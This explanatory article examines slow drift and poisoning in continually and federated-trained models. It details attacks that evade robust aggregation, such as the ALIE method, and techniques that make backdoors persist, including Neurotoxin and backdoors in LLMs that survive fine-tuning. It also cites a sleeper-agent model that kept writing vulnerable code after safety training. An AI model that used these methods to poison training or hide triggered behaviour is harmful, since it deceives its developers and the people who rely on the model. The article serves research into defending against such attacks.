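# Slow cumulative drift in continually trained models

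## What is an update round, and what do per-round checks examine?

Slow cumulative drift happens when a machine-learning model gradually moves away from what its developers intended, through a long series of changes that each look harmless. Only a model that keeps changing can drift this way, and most language models in public use rarely change. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), developers usually train on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers, and give users a new model every few months. Between releases, the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change, whatever users type.

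A continually trained model keeps learning from material sent by its users or their devices, and its parameters may change many times a day. Developers mostly want this outside influence because they lack data on how people actually type or write code. But some contributors may be hostile or have faulty equipment, so the developer needs to check what they send before it reaches the model. The usual checks examine one batch of contributions at a time.

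### One round of federated averaging

The standard method for training on many people's devices is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed so that phones could improve a shared model without uploading their owners' photos or messages. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in update rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the contributors (devices here; papers also say "clients" or "workers") and sends each of them the current parameters *w*. Each device then trains on its own data. It splits the data into small batches, computes for each batch the direction in which the parameters would have to move to reduce the error, and moves them a little that way, perhaps over several passes. It ends up with slightly different parameters, and the difference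 between these and the ones it received is its update, *u*. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i p_i\, u_i$$

Here *t* is the round number and *p* is a contributor's share of the training examples used in that round. The result is the starting point for round *t* + 1.

Every round begins by sending all contributors the same model, because averaging the parameters of networks that started from different points can give a bad model. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points. When the two networks started from the same point, their average did better on the whole training set than either network alone. Sharing a starting model also means that every contributor builds on whatever the previous round put into it.

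### Two systems in use

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, was one of the first Google products to use federated learning (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*). The models that suggest the next word have a few million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that each round required updates from at least 6,500 phones, and that training a model took between 430 and 3,600 rounds. The phones came from populations of roughly 0.8 million (Portuguese in Portugal) to 16.6 million (Portuguese in Brazil).

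The paper does not give the length of a round, but its participation rules allow a rough estimate. A phone that had contributed to the German next-word model had to wait 48 hours before contributing again, and the shortest gap between two contributions from one phone was 212 rounds. That works out to about a hundred rounds a day. No phone contributed more than eight times to the training of any of these models. Google typically tested and deployed a model only after training had ended, so the copy on users' phones stayed the same until the next launch.

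Cursor, a code editor, has a shorter loop between training and release. It needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its Tab model and collect the data for the next training step. Tab predicts the programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jain explains the training signal with a simplified reward: 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, minus 0.25 if the user rejects it, and zero if the model makes no suggestion. A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

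By March 2026 the company was doing something similar with Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that it produced a new version as often as every five hours, each using billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions. Each new version must pass a set of evaluations without significant regressions before release. Cursor's posts give the number of requests and tokens but not the number of people. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, put the editor's daily users above one million in December 2025, which is only a rough guide to how many people contributed data.

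Gboard aggregates updates computed by separate contributors, while Cursor pools its users' interactions and computes the update centrally. Most defences in the research literature compare contributors' updates with one another, which is impossible at Cursor because its users don't submit updates. They influence the model through the rewards, so a defence has to work on the pooled data or on the finished version of the model.

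### What the attacker can do

How much harm a contributor can do depends on the attacker's assumed abilities, which are extensive in the literature. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) set out the usual assumptions in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. A fraction δ of the *n* contributors is Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants that may send anything, through malice or a fault. The others follow the protocol, and their updates differ only by random noise of limited variance, σ². The Byzantine contributors can see everything the honest ones compute. The same contributors are Byzantine in every round, and any defence that keeps records depends on this assumption. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) also let the attackers know the learning algorithm and coordinate what they send.

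This is a worst case, because a hacked phone cannot read the updates of 6,499 other phones. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) therefore consider an attacker who sees only the data of the contributors under its control. They point out that this may be enough, because if everyone's data come from the same source, the attacker can estimate the average and spread of the other updates from a representative handful.

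The value of δ is also somewhat doubtful. The main results of Baruch and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a fifth of the contributors. To supply even 1% of a Gboard round, an attacker needs 65 phones in it. Because the server draws on the whole population, the attacker must control about 1% of that population, which is about 8,000 phones for the smallest population and 166,000 for the largest. In a small company with twenty contributors, an attacker who controls just one of them already has 5%.

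### The rules, on five updates

Suppose a model has a single parameter and five contributors. Four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.075. The fifth sends 20, which raises the average to 4.86. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server combines updates using any fixed, non-zero weights, one Byzantine contributor who knows the other updates can set the result to any value. In this example, to make the average −3, the attacker needs the five updates to total −15. The honest updates total 4.3, so it sends −19.3.

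Norm clipping, the simplest remedy, limits how long an update may be. Any update longer than a limit *C* shrinks to that length and keeps its direction:

$$u_i' = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

With *C* = 2, the 20 becomes 2 and the average falls to 1.26. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) derives this formula from a cruder rule, under which the server ignores every update above the limit. The two rules are equivalent against an attacker who knows the limit, because that attacker will always stay within it. Clipping depends only on an update's length. If the fifth contributor had sent −20, clipping would have changed it to −2, which is still far from the other four values, and the average would have been 0.46, less than half the honest figure.

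The other rules compare the updates with one another. The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and returns the middle value:

$$[\mathrm{med}(u_1,\dots,u_n)]_j = \mathrm{median}\big([u_1]_j,\dots,[u_n]_j\big)$$

where *j* numbers the parameters. On the five updates it returns 1.1, and it would return 1.1 just the same if the wild update were 20 million. In a model with many parameters the middle values come from different contributors, so the combined update may be one that nobody sent.

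The trimmed mean removes a fraction β of the values at each end and averages what is left, the set *U*:

$$[\mathrm{trim}_\beta(u_1,\dots,u_n)]_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

With β = 0.2 it drops one value from each end, here 0.8 and 20, and returns 1.17. An honest update has gone out with the bad one, which is the price of not knowing beforehand from which side the attack will come. Yin and colleagues showed that for strongly convex problems (roughly, those where the error has the shape of a single bowl) the trimmed mean does about as well as anything could. If every contributor holds *s* data points, no method can get its error below the order of

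$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n s}}$$

and the trimmed mean attains this, up to logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of parameters. The second term shrinks as more contributors join. The first does not, so long as the attackers keep their share. Robust aggregation at its best puts a bound on the attackers' influence and leaves some of it in place.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, picks one contributor's update and discards all the others. If the rule is to withstand *f* Byzantine contributors, it scores each update by its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 updates nearest to it, a set written *N*, and returns the update with the lowest score:

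$$\mathrm{Krum}(u_1,\dots,u_n) = u_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

The guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so five contributors are just enough to tolerate one attacker, and each update is scored on its two nearest neighbours. The update 0.8 scores 0.13, the sum of its squared distances to 1.0 (0.04) and 1.1 (0.09). The updates 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, and 20 scores about 703. Krum returns 1.0, which has the lowest score. Krum counts only near neighbours to guard against collusion. If it counted the distances to all the updates, one attacker could send an extremely distant update to pull the group's centre away from the honest updates, and a second could place its own update at the new centre and be selected.

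Krum is weak in large models because it adds up the distance over all the parameters, so an attacker can make a large change to one parameter among millions while barely raising the total. Bulyan, which *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced, addresses this by combining two of the rules above. It runs Krum repeatedly until it has selected *n* − 2*f* updates, then, for each parameter, averages the *n* − 4*f* selected values closest to the median. This protection needs more honest contributors. Baruch and colleagues give the maximum number of attackers as (*n* − 3)/4, so tolerating one attacker takes at least seven contributors, and Bulyan does not apply to the five in the example. With two more honest updates, say 0.9 and 1.2, the first stage would select five values and the second would average three of them. Even if the first stage selected the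 20, the second would drop it, and the result would lie between 0.9 and 1.24 whichever five values Krum had picked.

### What the rules cost, and what they leave out

All the rules that look for the middle treat unusual updates as suspect, so they can do damage even when there is no attacker. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of honest contributors each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median and Krum must return +1 or −1. They also trained a model on handwritten digits, with half the examples in one class, a quarter in a second, and so on. The model learned the two most common classes and ignored the other eight. They warn of the same problem in language tasks, which have many rare cases. In a shared keyboard model, updates from people with uncommon vocabularies would presumably be among the first thrown out.

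Privacy measures also limit which checks the server can run. Gboard clips updates and adds random noise, mainly to keep the finished model from memorising any one person's typing. For its US English and European Spanish models, Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Without the individual updates, the server cannot apply the median, the trimmed mean or Krum in the forms given here. Clipping still works because each phone clips its own update before sending it, but a phone running altered software can skip this step. In the British English model, *C* was 5 and each round had 6,500 phones, so a phone running unaltered software could shift the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008.

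That figure applies to a single round, as does every other guarantee of this kind. Baruch and colleagues observed in 2019 that all existing defences worked on each round separately, and built an attack that passed them. Karimireddy and colleagues pointed out that if the contributors' names are shuffled afresh in every round, a rule that uses only the current round's updates will produce exactly the same model. Clipping, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan are all such rules. This was partly deliberate, since McMahan and colleagues argued on privacy grounds that updates should be short-lived and that the server did not need to know who sent them. In the example, the contributor at 1.4 was the highest of four honest people. If that contributor sends the highest acceptable value in each of the next thousand rounds, the rules will handle the thousandth exactly as they handled the first,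 because none of them stores who sent what.

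## Why do small pushes add up?

A contributor whose updates lean slightly in one direction is hard to spot in a single round, because honest updates vary too. Suppose honest updates scatter around the right value with standard deviation σ, and one contributor's updates have the same scatter but are shifted by *b* = 0.3σ every round. If the scatter follows a bell curve, 38% of honest updates in any round lie more than 0.3σ from the right value in that direction, so a shift of this size does not stand out.

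Over many rounds the push and the noise grow at different rates. The pushes all have the same sign, so after *T* rounds they total *bT*. The random errors partly cancel. When errors are independent their variances add, which gives a total variance of *T*σ² and a typical total of σ√*T*. After one round the push is 0.3σ against noise of σ. After 100 rounds it is 30σ against 10σ, and after 10,000 it is 3,000σ against 100σ. The push overtakes the noise when

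$$T = \left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

which is 11 rounds here. An attacker who pushes a tenth as hard has to wait a hundred times as long, about 1,100 rounds. In a system that runs a hundred rounds a day, that is eleven days.

The server applies an average of many updates, and averaging shrinks the noise without changing the attackers' share. If a fraction δ of *n* contributors bias their updates by *b* in the same direction, the average shifts by δ*b*, while its noise falls from σ to about σ/√*n*. If 65 of the 6,500 phones in a Gboard round are hostile and each biases its update by 0.3σ, the average shifts by 0.003σ per round, against noise of about 0.012σ. The accumulated shift overtakes the accumulated noise after about 17 rounds, or about four hours at the rate estimated earlier. The noise that Google adds for privacy would lengthen this. The hostile phones can differ from round to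 round, as long as they all push in the same direction.

### The pull of honest training

So far nothing has resisted the push. In real training, honest contributors compute their updates from the current model, so once the model has moved away from the best setting their updates point back towards it. The simplest case is a model with one parameter *x*, a best value *x*\*, and a loss (the error that training tries to reduce) shaped like a bowl:

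$$f(x) = \frac{\mu}{2}(x - x^*)^2$$

The gradient, or slope, is μ(*x* − *x*\*). The number μ is the curvature, which sets how fast the pull grows with distance. In each round the server takes a step of size η against the gradient, to which the attackers have added *b*:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\big[\mu\,(x_t - x^*) + b\big]$$

The model stops moving when the pull equals the push. That happens at a distance *b*/μ from the best value, where the loss exceeds its minimum by *b*²/(2μ). A model that starts at the best value reaches, after *t* rounds, a distance of

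$$\frac{b}{\mu}\Big[1 - (1 - \eta\mu)^t\Big]$$

For *b* = 0.3 and η = 0.1 the formula gives these distances:

| Rounds | Steep bowl (μ = 1) | Nearly flat (μ = 0.01) | Flat (μ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 19 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 30 | 300 |

The model stops drifting within a few dozen rounds in the steep bowl, but in the nearly flat one it is still moving after a thousand. For the first hundred rounds in the nearly flat bowl, it behaves almost as if there were no pull. The loss is a poor early indicator of this drift. After 100 rounds, the excess loss is 0.045 in the steep bowl and 0.041 in the nearly flat one, although the second model has moved about ten times as far. The difference shows up in the loss only much later, when the nearly flat case settles at an excess loss of 4.5.

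Developers often shorten the steps late in training to reduce the noise, but this doesn't change the offset, because η does not appear in *b*/μ. If the average update has noise of standard deviation 1, the model in the steep bowl jitters around its resting point by about 0.23 when η is 0.1 and by 0.07 when η is 0.01. The resting point is 0.3 away from the best value in both cases, and the model takes longer to reach it with shorter steps.

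### A limit on rules that ignore the sender

Karimireddy and colleagues determined how large *b* can be if the server screens every round. Their answer covers all the rules they call permutation-invariant, which produce the same model even if someone reshuffles the contributors' names in every round.

The per-round rules described earlier all belong to this class because they keep no record of what each contributor sent before, and so have no use for contributors' names. Some rules with memory belong to it too. A server that averages its own past results, or stores every update without the names, is still permutation-invariant. A server leaves the class only if it links updates from the same contributor or uses knowledge from outside the round to favour particular contributors.

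The theorem says that for any permutation-invariant procedure, any curvature μ and any share δ of attackers, there is a problem on which the model after *t* rounds still has an expected excess loss of

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}_t)] - f(x^*) \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of". More rounds do not bring the error below this floor. The expression has the same form as *b*²/(2μ) with *b* = σ√δ, so the theorem in effect gives the size of the push that such a server cannot rule out. If δ were 4%, that push would be a fifth of the honest standard deviation.

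The proof describes two worlds that a server cannot tell apart, each with 100 contributors. In the first world, all contributors are honest, and each sends 5 with probability 4% and 0 otherwise in every round. The fives are real information, perhaps from people who have just typed a rare word. The true mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is just under 1. In the second world, honest contributors always send 0 and attackers send all the fives, so the true mean is 0. The proof adds these numbers to the ordinary pull towards zero, so the best value of the parameter is 0.2/μ in the first world and 0 in the second.

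One might try to build the second world from four attackers who send 5 in every round. Any single round with four fives and 96 zeros could indeed come from either world. But in the first world the number of fives varies, from perhaps one in some rounds to eight in others, and a server that saw exactly four every time would soon become suspicious, even without knowing any names. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore have the attackers vary the number of fives to match the random count of the first world. This takes some attackers in reserve. The proof sets the attackers' share at six times the rate of fives, so a rate of 4% needs 24 attackers among the 100. It also requires that

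$$\delta n \ge 4\,(1 + \log t)$$

which means that 24 attackers suffice for about 148 rounds, and 240 among 1,000 contributors for more rounds than anyone will ever run. Under this condition there is at least an even chance that the attackers can match the count in every round. The factor of six looks generous, since a round with more than 24 fives would practically never occur at a rate of 4%.

When the counts match, the server receives the same lists in both worlds, apart from their order, so a permutation-invariant procedure must produce the same model in both. The plain average gives about 0.2, which is right in the first world and wrong in the second. The median gives 0, which is right in the second world but ignores every rare word in the first. Clipping at 2 turns the fives into twos and gives about 0.08, which is wrong in both. The best compromise is to stop halfway, at 0.1/μ, which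 leaves an excess loss of 0.005/μ in either world.

The server can easily tell the two worlds apart if it knows who sent each value. After 100 rounds it has received about 400 fives. In the first world, each contributor has sent about four of them. In the second, 24 contributors have sent about 17 each and the other 76 have sent none. Worker momentum (a running average of each contributor's own gradients) and running totals both use this difference. However, Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set of contributors can be hostile in every round, the floor applies to every algorithm, even one that keeps records. They suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot return under a new name or pose as several people.

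The theorem is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that attackers can make any rule that ignores history "eventually diverge". For a given μ, the floor stays fixed however long training lasts, and it grows without limit only as the bowl flattens. The theorem also proves only that a bad problem exists, not that a particular keyboard model will be affected. The bad problem has a single parameter and a noise distribution chosen to hide the attack, in which honest updates are usually zero and occasionally very large.

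Attackers can do less when honest updates are less noisy. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if no honest update is longer than a known limit ρ, a server that clips at ρ confines the attackers to a shift of about δρ. In the bowl above, that shift raises the loss by at most δ²ρ²/(2μ). When δ is 4%, this is 25 times smaller than the same expression with δ in place of δ². The offset remains and still grows as μ shrinks, but experiments are needed to measure how much it harms a real network.

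### After the pushing stops

If an attacker loses its devices or the server expels it, honest training in the one-parameter model multiplies the remaining offset by 1 − ημ each round. With η = 0.1, half of the offset is gone after seven rounds in the steep bowl and after about 690 in the nearly flat one. The offset therefore lasts longest in the flatter directions, where a push can also move the model farthest, and it never shrinks where the loss is completely flat.

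Experiments on this mostly concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so honest training has little reason to correct it. General loss of quality is probably shorter-lived, because reducing the ordinary loss is exactly what honest training does. To see what happens to a backdoor, let *L*ₐ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and *L*ₕ the honest loss. One small honest step changes the attacker's loss by approximately

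$$\Delta L_a \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_a \cdot \nabla L_h$$

Honest training undoes a backdoor if its gradient points in the opposite direction to the backdoor's gradient. If the two gradients are at right angles, honest training leaves the backdoor alone, and if they point the same way, it strengthens the backdoor. Attackers have learned to create the conditions for the last two cases.

Early backdoors in federated learning faded quickly. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) explains this with a backdoor that depends on a single weight. Once the attacker has gone, any honest device may send an update that moves the weight back, and the chance that none has done so falls with every round. The paper also relies on an earlier observation that most of the length of an honest gradient lies in a few of its coordinates. Its attacker downloads the previous round's combined update, finds the coordinates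 that changed most (the top 1%, say), and leaves those out of its own update. The backdoor therefore ends up in weights that honest devices rarely change.

The Neurotoxin paper measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds it still worked more than half the time after the attacker left. In a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor had a lifespan of 11 rounds and stopped working altogether after 24. The Neurotoxin version had a lifespan of 67 rounds and still worked occasionally after 170. When the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the Neurotoxin version 122. With 100 devices in each round, the lifespans were 56 and 154 rounds respectively, although the attacker had sent only 150 of the 300,000 updates. All these experiments used norm clipping at the tightest limit that did not disturb normal training, so the backdoors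 entered and survived despite a per-round check.

Two further results fit the picture of flat directions. When the server added a little random noise to the model, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, while Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the noise reaching every coordinate, including those that honest training barely changes, where their backdoor had been safe. On an image task, they also found that the attacker's loss had lower curvature under Neurotoxin, so later weight changes damaged the backdoor less. This curvature is different from μ, which describes the honest loss, but lower curvature in either loss helps the backdoor last longer.

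Later attacks have lasted much longer. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious contributors attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and their backdoor then worked more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds. The attack makes the network represent inputs with the trigger much like genuine examples of the target class, so the backdoor conflicts less with what honest contributors teach. In a test on small images in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds. The success rate of Neurotoxin's backdoor gradually declined, while that of the paper's own backdoor, which adjusts the trigger during the attack, stayed high.

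*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares continuous and occasional attacks on a model that four organisations jointly train to spot crimes in surveillance video. One of the four taught the model to ignore crimes in poor light, either in every round of the attack or only now and then. The occasional attack was far less visible, lowering ordinary accuracy by 1.7 percentage points under federated averaging, compared with 7.5 for the continuous attack. However, at its peak it also fooled the model less often (57% of dark scenes, compared with 77%).

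The results on persistence are mixed. In the most striking setting, the occasional attack's success rate took 250 rounds to settle below 25%, while the continuous attack's took only 53. Averaged over five settings, the occasional attack took 120 rounds and the continuous attack 82. Under FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that discourages contributors from straying far from the shared model, the occasional attack took 119 rounds and the continuous attack 136. In one setting, neither attack's success rate had settled below 20% after 919 honest rounds, but some of that may be ordinary error, since any such model misses some crimes in the dark. The experiment also had only four contributors, which makes it very different from a system with thousands.

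Outside federated learning, researchers have asked whether a backdoor survives when a model goes on to learn entirely new tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) reports that three established kinds of backdoor failed after two or three new tasks. But the new tasks changed some parts of the network less than others. After four more tasks, the weights of the 200 neurons that mattered most for the first task had changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen neurons. A backdoor placed in the important neurons during training on one task kept a success rate of roughly 82 to 95% over five to ten tasks, mostly in small image models. When Guo and colleagues started the attack at different points in the sequence, its success rate fell by less than 2% per task on average.

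This attack takes almost the opposite approach to Neurotoxin, which uses weights that benign training barely updates. It uses weights that later training leaves unchanged because the model needs them for an old task. Several continual-learning methods deliberately protect such weights by penalising changes to them, so they also protect the backdoor.

Language models show the same side effect. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and then trained them further on clean data. A plain backdoor kept 70% of its initial success in the smallest model but only 0% and 5% in the two larger ones. (In the largest, it had succeeded only 46% of the time at the start.) They then built a backdoor with trigger words chosen to bring its gradient closer to that of the clean task. In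 one comparison, the cosine similarity of the two gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was 0.60, compared with 0.20 for a plain backdoor. The better-aligned backdoor kept 99 to 100% of its success in all three models, even after further training on programming and mathematics.

The further training mixed in old examples from the original task, a common way to stop a model from losing earlier skills. The old examples also helped preserve the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left them out in the largest model, accuracy on the original task fell from 88% to 81%, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 67%.

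Reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses to update its models, does not reliably remove backdoors either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model trained to write vulnerable code when it saw a trigger still did so after reinforcement learning meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. In that experiment, as in those of Guo and Cui, the attacker controlled a whole stage of training. A contributor who supplies one update among thousands has much less control, and the behaviour's persistence matters only if they can get it into the model first.

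## How can an attack hide within the variation of honest updates?

The attacker has to make the size of the push, *b*, large enough to do harm but small enough that the server's aggregation rule doesn't discard the push. *A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch and colleagues, describes an attack that sets the size by measuring how much honest updates vary and staying inside that range. Later papers call this attack ALIE.

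### Choosing the size of the shift

The attacker first lets its own contributors train honestly. For each parameter *j*, it computes the mean and standard deviation of their results, and then all of its contributors send the same value:

$$u_j = \bar{u}_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

Twelve contributors give a rough estimate of the mean, with a typical error of σ/√12, or about 0.3σ. This error changes at random from round to round, but the shift *z*σ adds up because a standard deviation is never negative, so the shift moves each parameter in the same direction every round. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) call attacks that build up like this "time-coupled" in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*.

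To find *z*, Baruch and colleagues ask how far out the attackers' value can lie and still be the median. Suppose 24 of 50 contributors are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest contributors whose values lie even further out than theirs. If *n* is the number of contributors and *f* the number of attackers, the number of honest "supporters" they need is

$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f$$

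The first preprint divides by all 50 contributors. It looks for the point on the bell curve with 48/50, or 96%, of values below it, which gives *z* = 1.75. But the attackers have already fixed their own 24 values, so the two supporters must come from the 26 honest contributors. The right condition is

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - f - s}{n - f}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. Here it is 24/26, or 92.3%, and *z* is about 1.43. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, wrote the condition in this form, and so do Özfatura and colleagues when they describe the attack.

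The difference matters because only about 4% of honest values lie beyond 1.75σ, an average of one out of 26, and the attackers need two. For any one parameter, the chance that at least two honest values lie further out is about 28% at 1.75σ and 60% at 1.43σ, so even the corrected value is far from certain to work. If only one honest value lies beyond theirs, the attackers still lose little, because the median falls halfway between their value and the highest honest value below it.

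With this many attackers, the median is vulnerable whatever they send. If all 24 sent a million, the median would be the average of the two highest honest values, which is typically about 1.8σ above the mean. Attackers send a smaller value because it can also get past rules that measure distance. Baruch and colleagues consider this an important advantage, since the attacker doesn't need to know which rule the server uses.

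### Why trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan accept it

The trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues tested differs slightly from the one defined earlier. For each parameter, it averages the *n* − 2*f* values closest to the median. In the example, it averages two values, and both come from the attackers if the attackers' value is the median.

The rule also fails when the attackers are too few to control the median. Suppose ten of 51 contributors send a value 1σ too high. This raises the median by about 0.3σ, and the rule then keeps the 31 values nearest the shifted median. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the rule keeps all ten malicious values and about 21 honest ones, and discards mostly low ones. The result is about 0.5σ too high. A plain average would be only 0.2σ too high, because it keeps the low honest values that balance the attack. The version that cuts equally from both ends would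 be off by about 0.3σ.

Krum fails because even honest updates are far from the mean in a large model. An honest update typically differs from the mean by about 1σ in each parameter, so over a million parameters its distance from the mean is about 1,000σ. An attack that shifts every parameter by 1σ (*z* = 1) is equally far from the mean, and one with *z* = 0.5 is only half as far.

Being identical also helps the malicious updates. If the squared distance from an honest update to the mean is one unit, two honest updates are about 2 units apart, and a malicious update is 1 + *z*² units from an honest one, or 2 when *z* = 1. With ten attackers among 51 contributors, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores about 78. A malicious one has nine copies of itself at distance zero and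 30 honest neighbours, so it scores about 60 and Krum selects it.

With 51 contributors and 12 attackers, Bulyan uses Krum to select 27 updates and then averages the three values closest to the median for each parameter. The averaging can fail if Krum selects all 12 malicious updates, which raises the attackers' share from 24% to 44%. All three averaged values can then be malicious even if only two of the 15 honest values lie further out than the attackers' values. When the attackers' values are 1σ from the honest mean, an average of 2.4 honest values lie further out.

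A simple check would catch identical updates, since two honest contributors would almost never send exactly the same million numbers. An attacker could hide the copies by adding a little noise to each one, but this would reduce their advantage under Krum somewhat.

### What the attack did to accuracy

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much harm a given shift does by having every contributor apply it, with no defence. They used two standard sets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The MNIST network had about 80,000 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network about a million. The best accuracy each model reached was:

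| Shift by all contributors | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

They suggest that the harder task suffers more because contributors disagree more about which way the parameters should move, so σ is larger.

In the main MNIST experiment, 12 of 51 contributors shifted their parameters by 1.5σ. Accuracy fell under every rule. It fell most under Krum, followed by Bulyan, the trimmed mean and plain averaging. By the rough scoring above, an honest update should have scored slightly better under Krum at 1.5σ, but Krum selected the malicious one. Real updates evidently don't scatter as evenly as that calculation assumes.

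On CIFAR-10, 20% of the contributors shifted their parameters by 1σ. The preprint reports that accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative drops, because a model with 59.6% accuracy can't lose 66 percentage points. The first table supports this reading. Krum returns a single contributor's update, so choosing a malicious one is equivalent to everyone shifting by 1σ, which left an accuracy of 20.9%. A relative drop of 66% leaves almost the same. The accuracies after the attack were therefore roughly:

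| Aggregation rule | Relative drop | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Even when only 5% of contributors were malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%, again presumably in relative terms.

The shifts in these experiments are larger than the formula allows. With 12 attackers among 51 contributors, the attackers need 14 of the 39 honest values to lie further out, which gives *z* = 0.36, or 0.60 by the preprint's count. Baruch and colleagues justify 1.5 by citing the 1.75 from their other example, where almost half the contributors are malicious. The attack works at these shifts, but the results don't show that the formula predicts where it will stop working.

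### Backdoors at a fifth of a standard deviation

A server that tests its model would notice accuracy falling to 20%. A backdoor is harder to notice, and Baruch and colleagues built one with *z* = 0.2. The attacker starts from the estimated mean parameters and trains for five rounds on a combined loss:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \left(\frac{w_j - \bar{w}_j}{z\,\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

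The first term rewards the wrong answer on images that contain the trigger. The second penalises each parameter for moving away from its mean, and the penalty grows quickly beyond *z*σ. The original formula also guards against division by a tiny σ. The attacker then moves any parameter still outside the range back to the nearest edge. The parameters can thus each move in whichever direction helps the backdoor, instead of all moving the same way.

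In one test, the trigger was a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of the image, meant to make the model answer "class 0". Twelve of the 51 contributors were malicious, and α was also 0.2. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and the share of trigger images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, MNIST | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 |
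|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Plain averaging | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |

On MNIST, the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under all three defences. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by between four and eight points, a drop that a developer might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. A narrower backdoor, which made the model misclassify one particular image, succeeded more than 95% of the time during training on both datasets. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 5.4 points.

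### Why averaging did best, and why it is no defence

Averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. When 24% of contributors shift their updates by 1.5σ, the average shifts by only 0.36σ. A rule that tries to select the most typical updates can choose the malicious ones and apply nearly the whole shift. Baruch and colleagues describe this in the published abstract as using the defences' power against them.

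A server still can't rely on plain averaging, because one enormous update can ruin the result. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could have one contributor send such an update while the rest carry out the hidden attack. Plain averaging also failed against a stronger version of the hidden attack. On MNIST, with *z* = 1 and α = 0.5, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on ordinary images was 95.6%.

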